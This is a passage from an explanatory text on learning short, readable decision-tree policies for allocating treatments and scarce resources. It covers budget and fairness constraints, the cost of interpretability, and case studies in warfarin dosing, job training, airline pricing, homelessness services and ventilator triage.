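Some of these goals conflict, a problem that *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022) examines for housing. Suppose that without help, 60% of group A and 50% of group B would stay out of homelessness, and that housing raises anyone's chance by 20 percentage points. If 20% of each group gets housing, 64% of group A and 54% of group B stay out of homelessness. Making these outcomes equal would require a housing rate 50 percentage points higher in group B than in group A. The solver can't choose between equal housing rates and equal outcomes, so a person has to.

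### Why a budget ties the leaves together

When there is a budget, a recursive search can no longer find the best subtree on each side of a test separately. Suppose a clinic has 20 places, and the largest possible gains on the two sides of the top test are as follows.

| Places used on that side | Gain on the left | Gain on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 13 |

Each side on its own does best with 20 places, but together they would take 40. The best plan gives each side 10 places, for a gain of 15. A search that kept only the best subtree for each side would have discarded both subtrees in this plan.

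STreeD gets round this by keeping the best subtree for each number of places used. With 100 places for one scarce treatment, it keeps up to 101 subtrees for each group of people, and with 100 places for each of two scarce treatments, it keeps up to 10,201. To enforce equal treatment rates, it must also count how many people each subtree treats in each of the groups being compared. A cap on the number of leaves works like a budget. A minimum number of people per leaf is easier to enforce because it can be checked one leaf at a time.

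Minimum outcome requirements are probably harder to enforce. Treatment scores are rarely whole numbers, so almost every subtree could have a different total for each group. The search can discard a subtree if another is at least as good in every respect, but a very large number could still remain.

A general-purpose solver needs no such lists, but the constraints can still slow it down. Justin and colleagues write that fairness constraints typically make learning problems harder because they involve everybody in the data at once. They add that solving takes similar effort with and without these constraints if the model already includes the variables they use, as it can for classification trees. With a budget, the solver may also have to branch on the leaf treatments, as in the four-patient example.

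### What the limits did in experiments

Jo and colleagues tested budgets on artificial data in which each of two treatments was best for about half of the people. They capped the share of people who could receive one of the treatments, trying caps from 5% to 40%. Without a cap, their trees chose the better treatment for up to 78% of new people. With a 5% cap, this fell to 57%.

Most of that fall is due to scarcity. If half of the people need a treatment and only 5% can have it, even a perfect policy makes the right choice for only about 55% of people. The reported 57% is slightly higher, so the trees presumably treated a little more than 5% of the new people. The solver enforces a budget only on the records used to learn the trees, so a clinic with a hard limit would need a margin or a waiting list.

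Their fairness experiment used the warfarin data. Without a constraint, White patients received the right dose less often than non-White patients. The median gap was 4 percentage points when past doses were assigned at random and 8 points when they came from distorted versions of the dosing formula. The researchers then required the estimated outcomes of the two groups to differ by at most δ, which they varied from 1 to 8 points. They kept doubly robust scores in the objective but used the direct method in the constraint, because its estimates were closer to the true averages.

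Smaller values of δ led to smaller real gaps, but the gaps didn't always stay within the limit. With random past doses and a limit of 1 point, the median gap was still about 2 points. In the other two settings, limits of 1 and 2 points brought the median gap to zero.

A policy can meet a limit on estimated outcomes but violate it in practice, because the estimates can be wrong. If the outcome model overestimates White patients' results by 3 points, a tree with an estimated gap of zero has a real gap of 3 points. The measured gap also varies by chance. Each test set had 1,386 patients. If half of them were White and the true rate of correct dosing were 80% in both groups, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 2 points. Limits on treatment rates are more dependable because checking them only requires counting people, not estimating outcomes.

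### Drawing lots

Several limits together can rule out every tree that assigns a single treatment in each leaf. The analyst can then let a leaf assign treatments at random, as in the example of the clinic that could treat only one of its two severe patients.

Many institutions would be reluctant to do this. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues write that giving different housing to people with the same features seems neither fair nor interpretable to policymakers and people seeking help (*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, 2023). They therefore looked for a policy that treats such people alike.

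But a lottery also produces better records. If a city draws lots, it knows every propensity exactly, and everybody in the lottery has some chance of each option, so two of the usual assumptions hold by design. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) develops this idea for programmes that sort people into priority queues and offer housing first come, first served. It tests its designs on ten years of records on 2,317 people in a large US county. It simulates the outcomes, with the same treatment effect for everybody, so the test can show how quickly a lottery would reveal an effect but not how large the effect of housing is.

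### Adjusting the data instead of the model

In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) change the features to make treatment rates more equal, then run an ordinary search for the best policy tree with no added constraints.

1. They divide people by gender and nationality into four groups, and replace each feature with the person's rank within their group. A Swiss man who earned more than 30% of Swiss men gets the same value as a foreign woman who earned more than 30% of foreign women.
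2. The search learns a tree from these ranks.
3. They convert each threshold back into francs or years, separately for each group.

When a feature has only a few values, many people tie. Everybody with a degree has the same value, for example, so the method ranks them at random. The final tree may then use another lottery to split the people at a threshold, sending, say, 80% one way and 20% the other.

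The researchers applied this to 64,262 unemployed people in German-speaking Switzerland, from the same administrative records that Knaus used. The trees could use age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. The outcome was again the number of months worked over the next 31. They measured fairness with Cramér's V, which is 0 if treatment is unrelated to gender and nationality and 1 if the relationship is perfect.

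| Policy | Months of work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree that can test gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that can't test them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Readable tree, adjusted features | 17.88 | 0.087 |
| Readable tree, adjusted features and scores | 17.88 | 0.077 |

Excluding gender and nationality from the tree's inputs was not enough, because age, earnings and degrees are related to both. Adjusting the features and scores removed more than two-thirds of the remaining association, with almost no loss in employment. Some association was still detectable because the method adjusts each feature separately, and combinations of features can still differ between groups. When the researchers looked only at work in the second year or the final year, fairness improved further, but the loss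 in employment was slightly greater.

The average outcome fell only slightly, but there was little benefit to lose. Even the tree that could freely use gender and nationality beat sending everyone on a computer course by only 0.04 months, or about a day of work. Some groups also saw much larger changes than the average. Compared with the unadjusted tree that couldn't test gender or nationality, about 5% of people were in clusters that lost one to two months of work on average, and another 5% were in clusters that gained about as much. Most of these people were older, with low past earnings. The study also didn't account for budgets. All of its trees assign everyone to a course, while caseworkers sent only about a quarter of people to any programme.

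A more basic objection is that the final tree has to use gender and nationality. It applies different thresholds to each group, so it can assign different courses to a Swiss man and a foreign woman with the same age, earnings and qualifications, which some people would call discrimination. An equal-rates constraint avoids this problem because the tree can meet it without testing either feature, though the policy value may be lower.

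### Pricing seats on an airline

The most complete account of such constraints in live use is about airline pricing. Drissi and colleagues used their rule-based method, COAT, to set a major airline's markup for premium seats over the economy fare. The "treatments" were 10 to 25 possible markups for each market, and the objective was revenue.

The researchers first estimated how likely each customer was to buy an upgrade at each markup, using about 43 million transactions from mid-2022 to mid-2023. The airline had tended to charge more when it expected high demand, so a naive model could wrongly show that raising prices sells more seats. They used doubly robust estimates to correct for this, and adjusted any demand curves that still looked implausible. Some markups were new and did not appear in the records, so for these they had to rely on the outcome model alone.

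The airline had to publish its prices through an industry system that accepts only certain attributes. The rules could therefore use the route, flight time, days between booking and departure, fare class and trip type, but not a passenger's loyalty status, even though the demand model used it. The airline also set the limit of 50 rules per market.

Other requirements concerned how the rules fitted together. Prices had to rise as departure approached, and two one-way upgrades could not undercut a return upgrade. The researchers had no live data on free seats, so they kept the predicted share of customers buying upgrades close to its past level. They also limited how often the new prices could be lower or higher than the old ones. If rule *j* covers *m*ⱼ past bookings and lowers the price for *c*ⱼ of them, the upper limit on price cuts is

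Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*z*ⱼ / Σⱼ *m*ⱼ*z*ⱼ ≤ *U*

This is a ratio of variables, but multiplying both sides by the denominator makes it linear:

Σⱼ (*c*ⱼ − *U* *m*ⱼ) *z*ⱼ ≤ 0

The program that generates rules discards any that break a restriction on a single rule, such as a ban on using two features together, so the solver doesn't have to handle these restrictions. This is an advantage of choosing whole rules, because such a ban is awkward to write for a tree built node by node.

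The test ran in 2023 in 12 markets, with 30 similar markets as controls. The airline ruled out a randomised trial because charging different prices to customers in the same situation raised legal and ethical concerns. The researchers instead used a synthetic control, a weighted average of revenue in the control markets. They chose the weights so that this average matched revenue in the test markets during the nine weeks before the launch, then compared the two afterwards. The airline updated its prices every week and extended the test from 12 weeks to 17.

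Upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9% higher than in the synthetic control. The gain rose from 0.5% in the first six weeks to 8.9% in the other eleven, an increase the researchers attribute to the system learning from a wider range of prices. Placebo tests, which look for similar effects where nothing changed, gave a p-value of 0.032.

Some of the figures don't quite agree. A simple average of the weekly gains is about 5.9%, so the later weeks must have counted for more. The paper also reports that revenue per upgrade rose by 16.4% while the share of customers buying one fell by "0.6%". If that were a relative fall, revenue per booking would have risen by nearly 16%, so the fall was probably 0.6 percentage points.

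The airline kept the system and projected $50–150 million a year in extra revenue from domestic markets. This is good evidence that a policy with many operational constraints can work in a real business, but weaker evidence for mixed-integer optimisation itself, because the system was compared with the airline's old, mostly flat prices and not with another way of choosing rules. Higher airline revenue is also very different from a benefit to the people who receive the treatment.

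### Allocating housing in Los Angeles

In June 2024, Los Angeles County had more than 75,000 homeless people and about 28,600 permanent housing places, many of them already occupied. Caseworkers there have used a survey that gives each person a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. A score of 8 or more gave priority for permanent housing with support services, a score of 4 to 7 led to a short-term rent subsidy, and a lower score led only to other services. Tang and colleagues point out that these thresholds were not based on outcomes or on how much housing was available.

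The score was also racially biased. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), White people tended to score higher than others, and the score did not measure vulnerability accurately. The county's housing authority has since revised the survey and now uses the score to decide who is eligible, not to rank people. Any rule that requires equal treatment at equal need would reproduce the bias in its measure of need.

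Tang and colleagues' policy assigns a penalty to each scarce option, and each person joins the queue for the option with the highest estimated outcome minus its penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.25 for supportive housing and 0.10 for a rent subsidy. If a person's estimated chance of staying out of homelessness is 0.80 with supportive housing, 0.70 with a subsidy and 0.50 with neither, subtracting the penalties gives 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50, so the person joins the queue for a subsidy.

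The prices come from the budget constraints. Once the prices are set, the policy can be applied to each person separately, even though everyone competes for the same housing. Finding the prices takes only a linear program, which has no integer variables, because the policy doesn't have to be a short tree. So a city can enforce budgets and fairness limits without mixed-integer optimisation if it gives up the tree.

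The researchers used records on 63,764 people assessed between 2015 and 2019. They learned the policy from the first three years and tested it on the last two. Rent subsidies were available for 14.2% of people, and two kinds of supportive housing had places for 4.1% and 4.6%. A good outcome meant no recorded return to a shelter or street outreach within two years.

Under the actual allocation, an estimated 59.5% of people had a good outcome. The new policy raised this estimate to 62.5%, which would mean about 500 more people leaving homelessness each year. Score thresholds learned from the same records reached only 59.8%. But relative to White people, Black people received supportive housing slightly less often under the new policy than under the actual allocation. A version that required each minority group to receive housing at least as often as White people corrected this, and lowered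 the estimated share of good outcomes by only 0.02 percentage points. It adjusts the prices for each racial group, so like the Swiss trees, it uses group membership directly.

These gains are estimates, since nobody has housed people according to the policy. The researchers used a model to predict the outcome for anyone the new policy would have treated differently. They checked that the predictions matched recorded outcomes on average, including within most racial groups, but the results still depend on the assumption that caseworkers did not act on important information missing from the records. The fairness constraints reduced the estimated average outcome very little, but that estimate is uncertain for the same reason, and the reduction may be larger for short trees, which have far fewer ways to satisfy a constraint.

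## How much benefit is lost by insisting on a short tree?

A short tree gives everyone in a leaf the same treatment, even if some of them would do better on a different one. The price of interpretability is the difference in value between the best unrestricted policy and the best readable one. In the earlier example with four patients, the best unrestricted policy scored 19 and the best tree with one test scored 18, a loss of 1 point, or 0.25 points per patient. A tree of depth two also scored 19, so it lost nothing.

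With real patients, nobody knows the true average outcomes under every treatment, so nobody can calculate exactly how much benefit a short tree loses. Instead, researchers usually learn a short tree and a black-box policy from the same records and compare how well they do on new people. Jo and colleagues call this difference the "price of interpretability" too, but unlike the true loss, it can be negative.

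They measure readability by decision complexity, the smallest number of parameters a model needs to determine one person's treatment. For a tree of depth two they count 7, from three tests and four leaves. The measure is crude, because a doctor using the tree for one patient needs only two of the tests and one leaf. Also, a policy that compares two short linear formulas can have a complexity of 6, although many people would find the tree easier to follow. But it is good enough to distinguish a tree from a forest with 100,000 parameters.

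### Two ways to fall short

Let π* be the best unrestricted policy, π_d the best tree of depth *d*, and π̂_d the tree an analyst actually learns. The learned tree's total shortfall has two parts:

Q(π*) − Q(π̂_d) = [Q(π*) − Q(π_d)] + [Q(π_d) − Q(π̂_d)]

The first bracket is the price of interpretability. It depends on the population and the depth limit, not on how many records are collected. The second bracket is the regret, which is the value lost because too few records or poor scores kept the analyst from finding the best tree of that depth. A flexible black box has little or no loss of the first kind but may have a large regret. The difference researchers measure between the black box and the tree is therefore roughly the price of interpretability, plus the tree's regret, minus the black box's regret.

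The measured difference can overstate the price of interpretability, as it did in Jo and colleagues' artificial data. Their one-test trees were right for 75% of new people, and a policy that compared the predictions of two linear regressions was right for 77%. They call this 2-point gap the price of interpretability. But the treatment helped exactly the people whose first feature was above zero, so a one-test tree could have been right every time. By the stricter definition, the price was zero, and all the trees' errors came from the learning process.

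Regret tends to be larger when there are more policies to choose from. According to Li and Yan (2024), in *Matching-Based Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager proved that regret with cross-fitted doubly robust scores is at most of the order of

√(VC(Π) / n)

Here *n* is the number of records and VC(Π) measures the complexity of the set of policies Π. The result covers two treatments and requires reasonably accurate outcome and propensity models. No method can guarantee a better rate in the worst case. Zhou and colleagues proved a similar bound for more than two treatments.

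VC(Π) is the largest number of people for whom the policies in Π can produce every possible combination of treatments. If trees test only weight, a tree with one threshold can produce any combination for two people of different weights. With three people, it can't treat the lightest and the heaviest without also treating the one in between, so VC(Π) is 2. A tree of depth two has three thresholds and can produce any combination for four people but not for five. Each extra level doubles VC(Π), so it takes twice as many records to keep the bound the same.

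In the following invented example, deeper trees have a lower price but a higher regret, which is 0.5 × √(VC(Π)/n).

| Depth | Price | Regret, 200 records | Total loss, 200 records | Regret, 5,000 records | Total loss, 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.141 | 0.151 | 0.028 | 0.038 |

With 200 records, depth two is best and depth four is worst, but depth four is best with 5,000 records. A simple set of policies can therefore do better on a small sample even when the truth is complicated.

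The bounds describe the worst case, so a hospital can't use them to predict which policy will perform best on its own data. Black-box methods also guard against fitting noise, for example by averaging many trees, and may perform much better than one would expect from their number of parameters.

### The warfarin experiment

Jo and colleagues measured the difference on the records of 4,386 warfarin patients. They didn't use the patients' real outcomes. Instead, they calculated each patient's correct dose from a formula published by the consortium that collected the data. If *W* is the weekly dose in milligrams, the formula begins

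√*W* = 5.6044 − 0.2614 × (age in decades) + 0.0087 × (height in cm) + 0.0128 × (weight in kg)

Further terms adjust for the two genes, race and other drugs. For a patient in their sixties who is 170 cm tall, weighs 80 kg and needs no other adjustment, the formula gives a medium dose of 6.1 mg a day. Two copies of the A variant of VKORC1 reduce the square root by 1.6974, which lowers the dose to 3.3 mg, still medium. Adding one copy of variant 3 of CYP2C9 reduces the square root by another 0.9357, which gives a low dose of 2.2 mg.

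The researchers added a little random noise to the result. A patient's outcome was 1 under the correct dose and 0 under either of the others. Past doses were random in one setting, came from the 6% distortion of the formula in another, and came from the 11% distortion in the third. Each setting had 25 pairs of training and test sets.

The black box predicted the outcome of each dose with a separate model and chose the dose with the best prediction. It used random forests, or a combination of random forests and logistic regression, and had a decision complexity of around 100,000. When past doses were random or came from the 6% version, the share of patients given the right dose was on average 5.75 percentage points higher with the black box than with the doubly robust trees of depth two. With the 11% version, the gap was only 0.77 points.

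Jo and colleagues report that the black box leads depth-four trees, which have a complexity of 31 by the same count, by 2.9, 0.0 and 0.0 points in the three settings. The two zeros probably understate how well the trees did. In the paper's results table, the trees score 84.8% across all three settings and the black box 83.7%. If the black box was 2.9 points ahead in the first setting, the trees must have been about 3 points ahead on average in the other two. Jo and colleagues may have reported negative leads as zero. The black box's results also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points against 3.5 for the trees.

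A tree can beat a black box here because the trees were learned from doubly robust scores, which correct for errors in outcome models, while the black box used its outcome models without correction. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of readability with the effect of better scores. An unrestricted policy learned from doubly robust scores might have beaten both.

The experiment can't show how much benefit is lost by insisting on a short tree either. Since the formula almost completely determines the right dose, the best unrestricted policy would choose correctly for nearly every patient. The black box was about 16 points short of that, so it is a poor stand-in for that policy. Both the black box and the trees also benefited from information that a hospital wouldn't have, because the researchers chose the black box's models by how well they predicted outcomes across the whole population,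 including outcomes that no real record would contain.

Finally, this experiment counts every wrong dose the same, so giving a low dose to someone who needs a high one is scored no worse than giving them a medium one. If a tree's mistakes were mostly near the boundaries between doses, which seems likely for a formula this smooth, counting errors would exaggerate the harm to patients.

### When short trees do well

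Hatamyar and Kreif (2023), in *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes*, measured the two kinds of loss separately. In simulations, they used the true treatment effects to find the best tree of depth two. They then learned trees from ordinary data with doubly robust scores and compared them with a black-box policy that treated everyone whose estimated effect was beneficial.

The results below come from the most complicated setting, in which several features affected who benefited. The black box and the tree's scores both used causal forests, which estimate treatment effects by averaging many trees. A policy that treats exactly the people who benefit would get 100%, and tossing a coin for each person would get 0%.

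| Outcome | People | Best possible tree of depth two | Learned tree | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500 | 66% | 38% | 43% |
| Common | 5,000 | 61% | 54% | 81% |
| Rare | 500 | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Rare | 5,000 | 79% | 73% | 73% |

With common outcomes and 500 people, the learned tree lost 34 points to the depth limit and another 28 to limited data. The black box lost 57 points, so the two performed similarly. With 5,000 people, the tree lost only 7 points to limited data but still 39 to the depth limit, and the black box performed much better. When the outcome was rare, affecting 2% to 6% of people, the black box had no clear advantage at either sample size.

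The perfect policy used a variable that the researchers hid from every method, so some of the loss in the third column isn't due to the depth limit. In a simpler setting with rare outcomes, only one recorded feature affected who benefited, so a tree needed just one test, yet the best tree reached about 80%. The hidden variable probably explains most of the shortfall with rare outcomes. With common outcomes, another black box reached 84% using only the recorded features, so at least 23 points of the tree's loss there came from the depth limit.

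The choice of scores could matter more than the choice between a tree and a black box. Hatamyar and Kreif also learned trees from the estimated effects instead of the noisier doubly robust scores. With common outcomes, 500 people and no recorded feature that affected who benefited, this raised the tree's result from 40% to 89%, while the black box reached 88%. Trees learned this way don't have the theoretical guarantees that Athey and Wager proved, so the improvement may not hold for every dataset.

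The benefit lost also depends on the shape of the treatment effect. Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020), who worked for the software company Interpretable AI, ran seven simulations with two treatments and ten features. They learned trees of up to depth five from between 100 and 5,000 records, tested them on 60,000 new people, and repeated everything 100 times. They compared the trees with two black-box methods, causal forests and a method that fitted a random forest for each treatment.

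When the treatment effect jumped at certain thresholds, the trees quickly became almost perfect, and in one case they needed less data than the causal forests. They also did well when the effect rose steadily with one feature, because one threshold is enough to separate the people who benefit from those who don't. When the effect depended on the sum of five features, the black boxes learned faster. When it depended on squared features, every type of tree stopped improving well short of the best policy, and the black boxes got much closer.

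In simulations with continuous doses by Amram and colleagues, the best trees matched the black box every time. Both policies relied on the same kind of predictive model and so probably shared many of its errors, which weakens this evidence. Amram and colleagues also applied their trees to grocery prices, where the estimated increase in revenue was 77%, against 66% for greedily grown trees. That test compared trees only with other trees, so it does not measure how much benefit is lost by requiring an interpretable policy.

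### Other kinds of readable rule

A short tree is only one kind of readable policy, and another kind may lose less benefit. *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search* (Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel, 2022) uses mixed-integer optimisation to learn policies that combine conditions with "and" and "or". Such a policy might treat patients who are under 60 with mild symptoms or under 40 with severe ones.

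The researchers compared "or" and "and" rules with trees, lists of if-then rules, a linear cut-off rule and a neural network. In their simulation, the right treatment depended on the sign of the product of four features. The trees did only slightly better than the linear rule, while the "or" and "and" rules did about as well as the neural network once the researchers allowed enough of them.

The simulation was particularly hard for trees. A tree has to test all four features on every path to determine whether their product is positive, which takes 15 tests and 16 leaves. The other format needs only eight rules, one for each combination of signs that calls for treatment. A tree of depth four could still express the policy exactly, so the poor result may partly reflect how the researchers learned the trees. As in the example with two gene variants, no single feature is informative, which makes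 the policy hard for greedy methods to learn.

Tschernutter and colleagues also learned a policy with up to five rules from a trial with 1,056 HIV patients and showed it to ten practitioners. Nine rated it more readable than not, and nine said they would consider using it. The researchers couldn't check whether it would lead to better outcomes than a black box, because nobody knows which treatment was best for each patient.

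### Rationing ventilators

The benefit lost by using a simple rule is easiest to grasp when the outcome is death. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) studied how a hospital should share out ventilators during a shortage. They used records on 807 patients with COVID-19 who went on ventilators at hospitals in the Bronx, New York, in spring 2020. Of these patients, 543 died, although the hospitals never ran out of ventilators.

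In this case, staff decide whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and then decide at 48 and 120 hours whether to continue. The researchers learned a small tree for each decision, using only the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. This policy gave low priority to patients with a score of at least 11 at the start, or at least 10 at the later reviews. The researchers compared it with a policy that used the same score but didn't have to be a tree, with New York State's official guidelines, and with first come, first served.

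They simulated a shortage 100 times for each policy. With 180 ventilators, the average numbers of deaths were:

| Policy | Deaths | Deaths above the 543 recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted policy | 568.5 | 25.5 |
| Tree policy | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| New York State guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |

Requiring a tree led to 5.6 more deaths among 807 patients, or 0.7% of them, than the unrestricted policy. The tree policy still achieved two-thirds of the unrestricted policy's improvement over first come, first served. Whether 5.6 more deaths is acceptable depends on the alternative. If a hospital would refuse a rule its staff couldn't read, the realistic alternative was the state guidelines, which led to almost nine more deaths than the tree policy.

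Using fewer patient features also gave better results. Adding age to the trees increased the number of deaths. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that more features left fewer patients in each category, which made their estimates of how patients' health would change less accurate. The unrestricted policy also did better with the SOFA score alone than with extra features.

The figure of 5.6 is only a rough estimate of the benefit lost. The search method was a heuristic that can miss the best tree, which would make the loss look too large. The researchers also optimised the unrestricted policy for a simplified model of the hospital but tested it in a more detailed simulation, where another policy might have done better. No patients in the records had been refused a ventilator, so the researchers had to assume a death rate for such patients, which is 99% in the figures above.

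### When treating everyone is better

A learned tree can also be worse than no tree. Li and Yan used data on 445 people from the National Supported Work programme, an American job-training scheme that randomly assigned 185 of them to training. The outcome was earnings in 1978. They learned trees of depth two with several methods, excluding race and ethnicity from the splits. They repeatedly divided the people into five groups, learned a tree from four and tested it on the fifth.

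| Policy | Average earnings, 445 people in the trial | Average earnings, with 429 people added |
|---|---|---|
| Train nobody | $4,618 | $5,782 |
| Train everyone | $6,245 | $6,614 |
| Tree from doubly robust scores | $5,840 | $6,595 |
| Best tree from matching | $6,039 | $6,959 |

In the trial, training everyone beat the best learned tree by about $200. Li and Yan suggest that the programme helped most participants, so there was little to gain from selecting among them. They also suggest that depth-two trees may be the wrong kind of policy for this problem. This second suggestion can't explain the shortfall, because a depth-two tree can assign training to everyone by giving the same answer in every leaf. The shortfall was regret, caused by learning from a few hundred people whose earnings varied widely.

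For the last column, the researchers added 429 people from a national survey who had not been through the programme. The best tree then beat training everyone by $345, perhaps because training was less useful for some of the people they added. But the combined data no longer came from a randomised trial, and the new people differed a lot from the original participants in race, marital status and past earnings. Estimates of how training would have affected them depend heavily on the outcome model, so the first comparison is more trustworthy.

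Neither comparison is precise. Repeating the process with different random divisions gave standard deviations of $130 to $260, which don't include the larger uncertainty about whether the same 445 people are typical. The same difficulty arose in the Swiss job-training studies, even with far more people, because their trees did only slightly better than sending everyone on a computer course.

Hatamyar and Kreif used records on 10,622 births in Indonesia to look for a rule for allocating subsidised health insurance. About 2.6% of the babies died before their first birthday. Using one set of scores, they estimated that a tree of depth two would lead to 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 births than doing the opposite of what it recommended. The same comparison gave 8 for the black box and 3 for insuring everyone. The standard error was about 5 for both the tree and insuring everyone. When they calculated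 the tree's figure from estimated effects instead, it fell to 6. The estimated benefit lost by choosing the tree over the black box could be positive or negative depending on the method.

When comparing treatment policies, an analyst should include the option of giving everyone the one treatment that works best overall. If a tree can't beat that option on people whose data wasn't used to choose the tree, a black box may offer no gain either.

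### Is there really a trade-off?

Rudin's view that readable models often lose little accuracy applies mainly to tabular data with meaningful features. One argument for it is that many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and at least one of them is probably readable. Rudin also assumes that analysts can improve the data after reading a model's results.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) formalise the question in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* by treating readable models as a subset of all the models an analyst could choose, without specifying which models belong in it. The best model in a subset can't be more accurate than the best model overall, so insisting on readability can reduce accuracy. With limited data, it can also improve accuracy, because fewer models can fit the noise. This argument takes the features and the data as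 fixed.

The two positions are compatible. The formal argument shows that the loss from insisting on a short tree can't be negative when data are unlimited, but the loss may be zero, and the argument doesn't show how often it is. Rudin makes an empirical claim about how often it is close to zero. The positions differ on whether to hold the dataset fixed. If reading a tree leads a hospital to find and correct an error in its records, the data improve for every method, and a comparison on a fixed dataset omits this benefit.

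The treatment studies mostly support Rudin's view when there are few records or when a few thresholds decide who benefits, but not when there are thousands of records and the best treatment depends on many features at once, as in the simulations with common outcomes. Short trees also do badly when there are many treatments to choose from, because a tree of depth two can assign at most four. If each of ten drugs is best for a tenth of patients, such a tree gives at least 60% of patients a drug that isn't the best for them.

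The measured loss of benefit also depends on which black box the tree is compared with. The comparisons here used random forests, causal forests and neural networks from 2024 or earlier. A better method would increase the measured loss wherever there is more to learn from the data, but it wouldn't do better where the records are too noisy.

A hospital can put a limit on the difference without estimating anyone's outcome. If a tree and a black box recommend the same treatment for 90% of patients, only the other 10% can do better or worse under one of them. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the two policy values can then differ by at most 0.1. To narrow this down, the analyst can average the difference in treatment scores over new patients:

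(1/n) Σᵢ [Γ_i(black box's treatment) − Γ_i(tree's treatment)]

Patients for whom the policies agree contribute zero to the difference between them, so much of the noise disappears. Doctors could also look at the patients for whom the policies disagree, to see whether the tree lacks a test it needs.

### Decisions that depend on images or text

Almost all of this evidence comes from tables of features such as age, weight and past earnings. A short tree can't use a scan or a doctor's notes directly. A test on the brightness of one pixel would be easy to read but useless, because the same pixel shows a different part of the body in every scan. If the best treatment depends on what a scan shows, a tree without that information could lose most of the benefit.

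Someone can first turn the scan into a feature, for example by having a radiologist measure a tumour. The benefit lost then depends on how much of the useful information the measurement captures. If a neural network makes the measurement, the tree can be more accurate, but a person can no longer follow every step from the scan to the treatment.

Bertsimas and Peroni (2024), in *Policy Trees for Prediction*, offer another compromise, in which a readable tree selects which model to use. In their hypothetical example, the models predict whether a hurricane will be severe when it reaches land. They include a logistic regression, a neural network that uses satellite images and a physics simulation. The tree tests wind speed, air pressure and the neural network's confidence, then selects one model, averages several, or makes no prediction because all of them are likely to be wrong.

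The same idea could work for treatment. A tree could send straightforward cases to a simple dosing rule, some of the others to an image-based model, and the most uncertain ones to a specialist. Bertsimas and Peroni tested their method on predictions, where they could check each model's answer against the truth. For treatments, an analyst would again have to estimate from past records how well each option works. Doctors could see from the tree why a patient went to the image-based model, but not why that model chose a particular treatment.

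## What can a reader of the tree still not see?

A reader can follow every step of a short tree without learning why those steps are in it. The tree doesn't show the models that produced its treatment scores, or the other trees that scored almost as well. It also can't show what doctors or caseworkers knew about people but never recorded, and these gaps in the data can make even a provably optimal tree harmful.

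### The models behind the scores

Because treatment scores usually come from black-box models, Rehill describes the resulting policy trees as "not strictly an interpretable model". A reader can see which treatment a tree assigns, but not how the records led to that tree. Rehill likens this to fitting a second model to explain a black box, the practice Rudin objects to. The comparison seems only half right. The evidence behind a policy tree is opaque, but the tree is itself the rule that assigns treatments, so it can't misdescribe that rule.

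*Policy Learning with Observational Data* uses a Californian welfare-to-work programme called GAIN as a test case, with pooled records on 19,170 people from four counties. The researchers made two defensible choices that nobody could discover by reading the tree. First, they left out race and gender, because the law doesn't allow officials to allocate places by either. The scores still had to adjust for race, because 81% of white registrants had been offered the programme, against 76% of the others, and white people also earned more without it. Second, the researchers subtracted a cost of $140 a quarter from everyone's estimated gain in earnings, so a leaf labelled "don't treat" could contain people whom the programme would help, though by less than $140 a quarter on average.

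Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning*, distinguish two reasons for making such models transparent. Analysts and officials need to understand the models well enough to use them properly ("usability"), and people subject to a policy need to be able to find out what went wrong and who was responsible ("accountability"). Accountability is hard to achieve because officials normally interpret a model's estimates before acting on them, so anyone investigating a bad decision has to reconstruct the official's reasoning as well as how the model produced its estimates. There is less to reconstruct if officials adopt a policy tree unchanged, but Rehill and Biddle don't consider it desirable to let a model assign treatments directly.

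They also tried replacing a black box with a readable model. Using a survey of 15,360 Australians and a forest of 50,000 trees, they estimated that an extra year of education raises income by $5,753 on average. When they cut the forest down to a single tree, its estimates for individuals differed from the full forest's by more than 50% on average. A tree trained to imitate the forest did much better, about as well as a forest of 100 trees, but they still thought simplification lost too much accuracy. They measured these errors against the full forest because nobody knows the true effects.

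Their best reply to the problem of opaque scores is that some of the models need checking more than interpreting. The outcome and propensity models are meant to correct for differences between people who received different treatments, and how they do this doesn't much matter as long as they succeed. If they fail, the analyst needs a better model or a different research design, and understanding the failed model may not help.

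One such check is to shuffle the treatments at random among the people in the records and run the analysis again. The estimated effect should fall to about zero. In the Australian data it fell to $9, with a standard error of $256. When the researchers shuffled incomes instead, they got −$716, with a standard error of $535, which is still compatible with zero but made them less confident in their model of who gets more education. Tests like these can expose a badly fitted model but not a missing feature, because shuffling also breaks the link between the treatment and anything unrecorded.

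### What to publish with the tree

Alongside the tree, an agency could publish a description of the score models that includes every feature they use and any cost built into the scores. Ranking the features by how much the models rely on them would help outsiders spot one that shouldn't be there, such as one recorded after treatment began.

It could also publish the range of the estimates. When Knaus predicted effects for the people whose records had trained the model, the predicted effects of vocational training ranged from −209 to 165 months of work, although the study covered only 31 months. Knaus switched to predicting effects for people left out of the training data, and those predictions were far less extreme.

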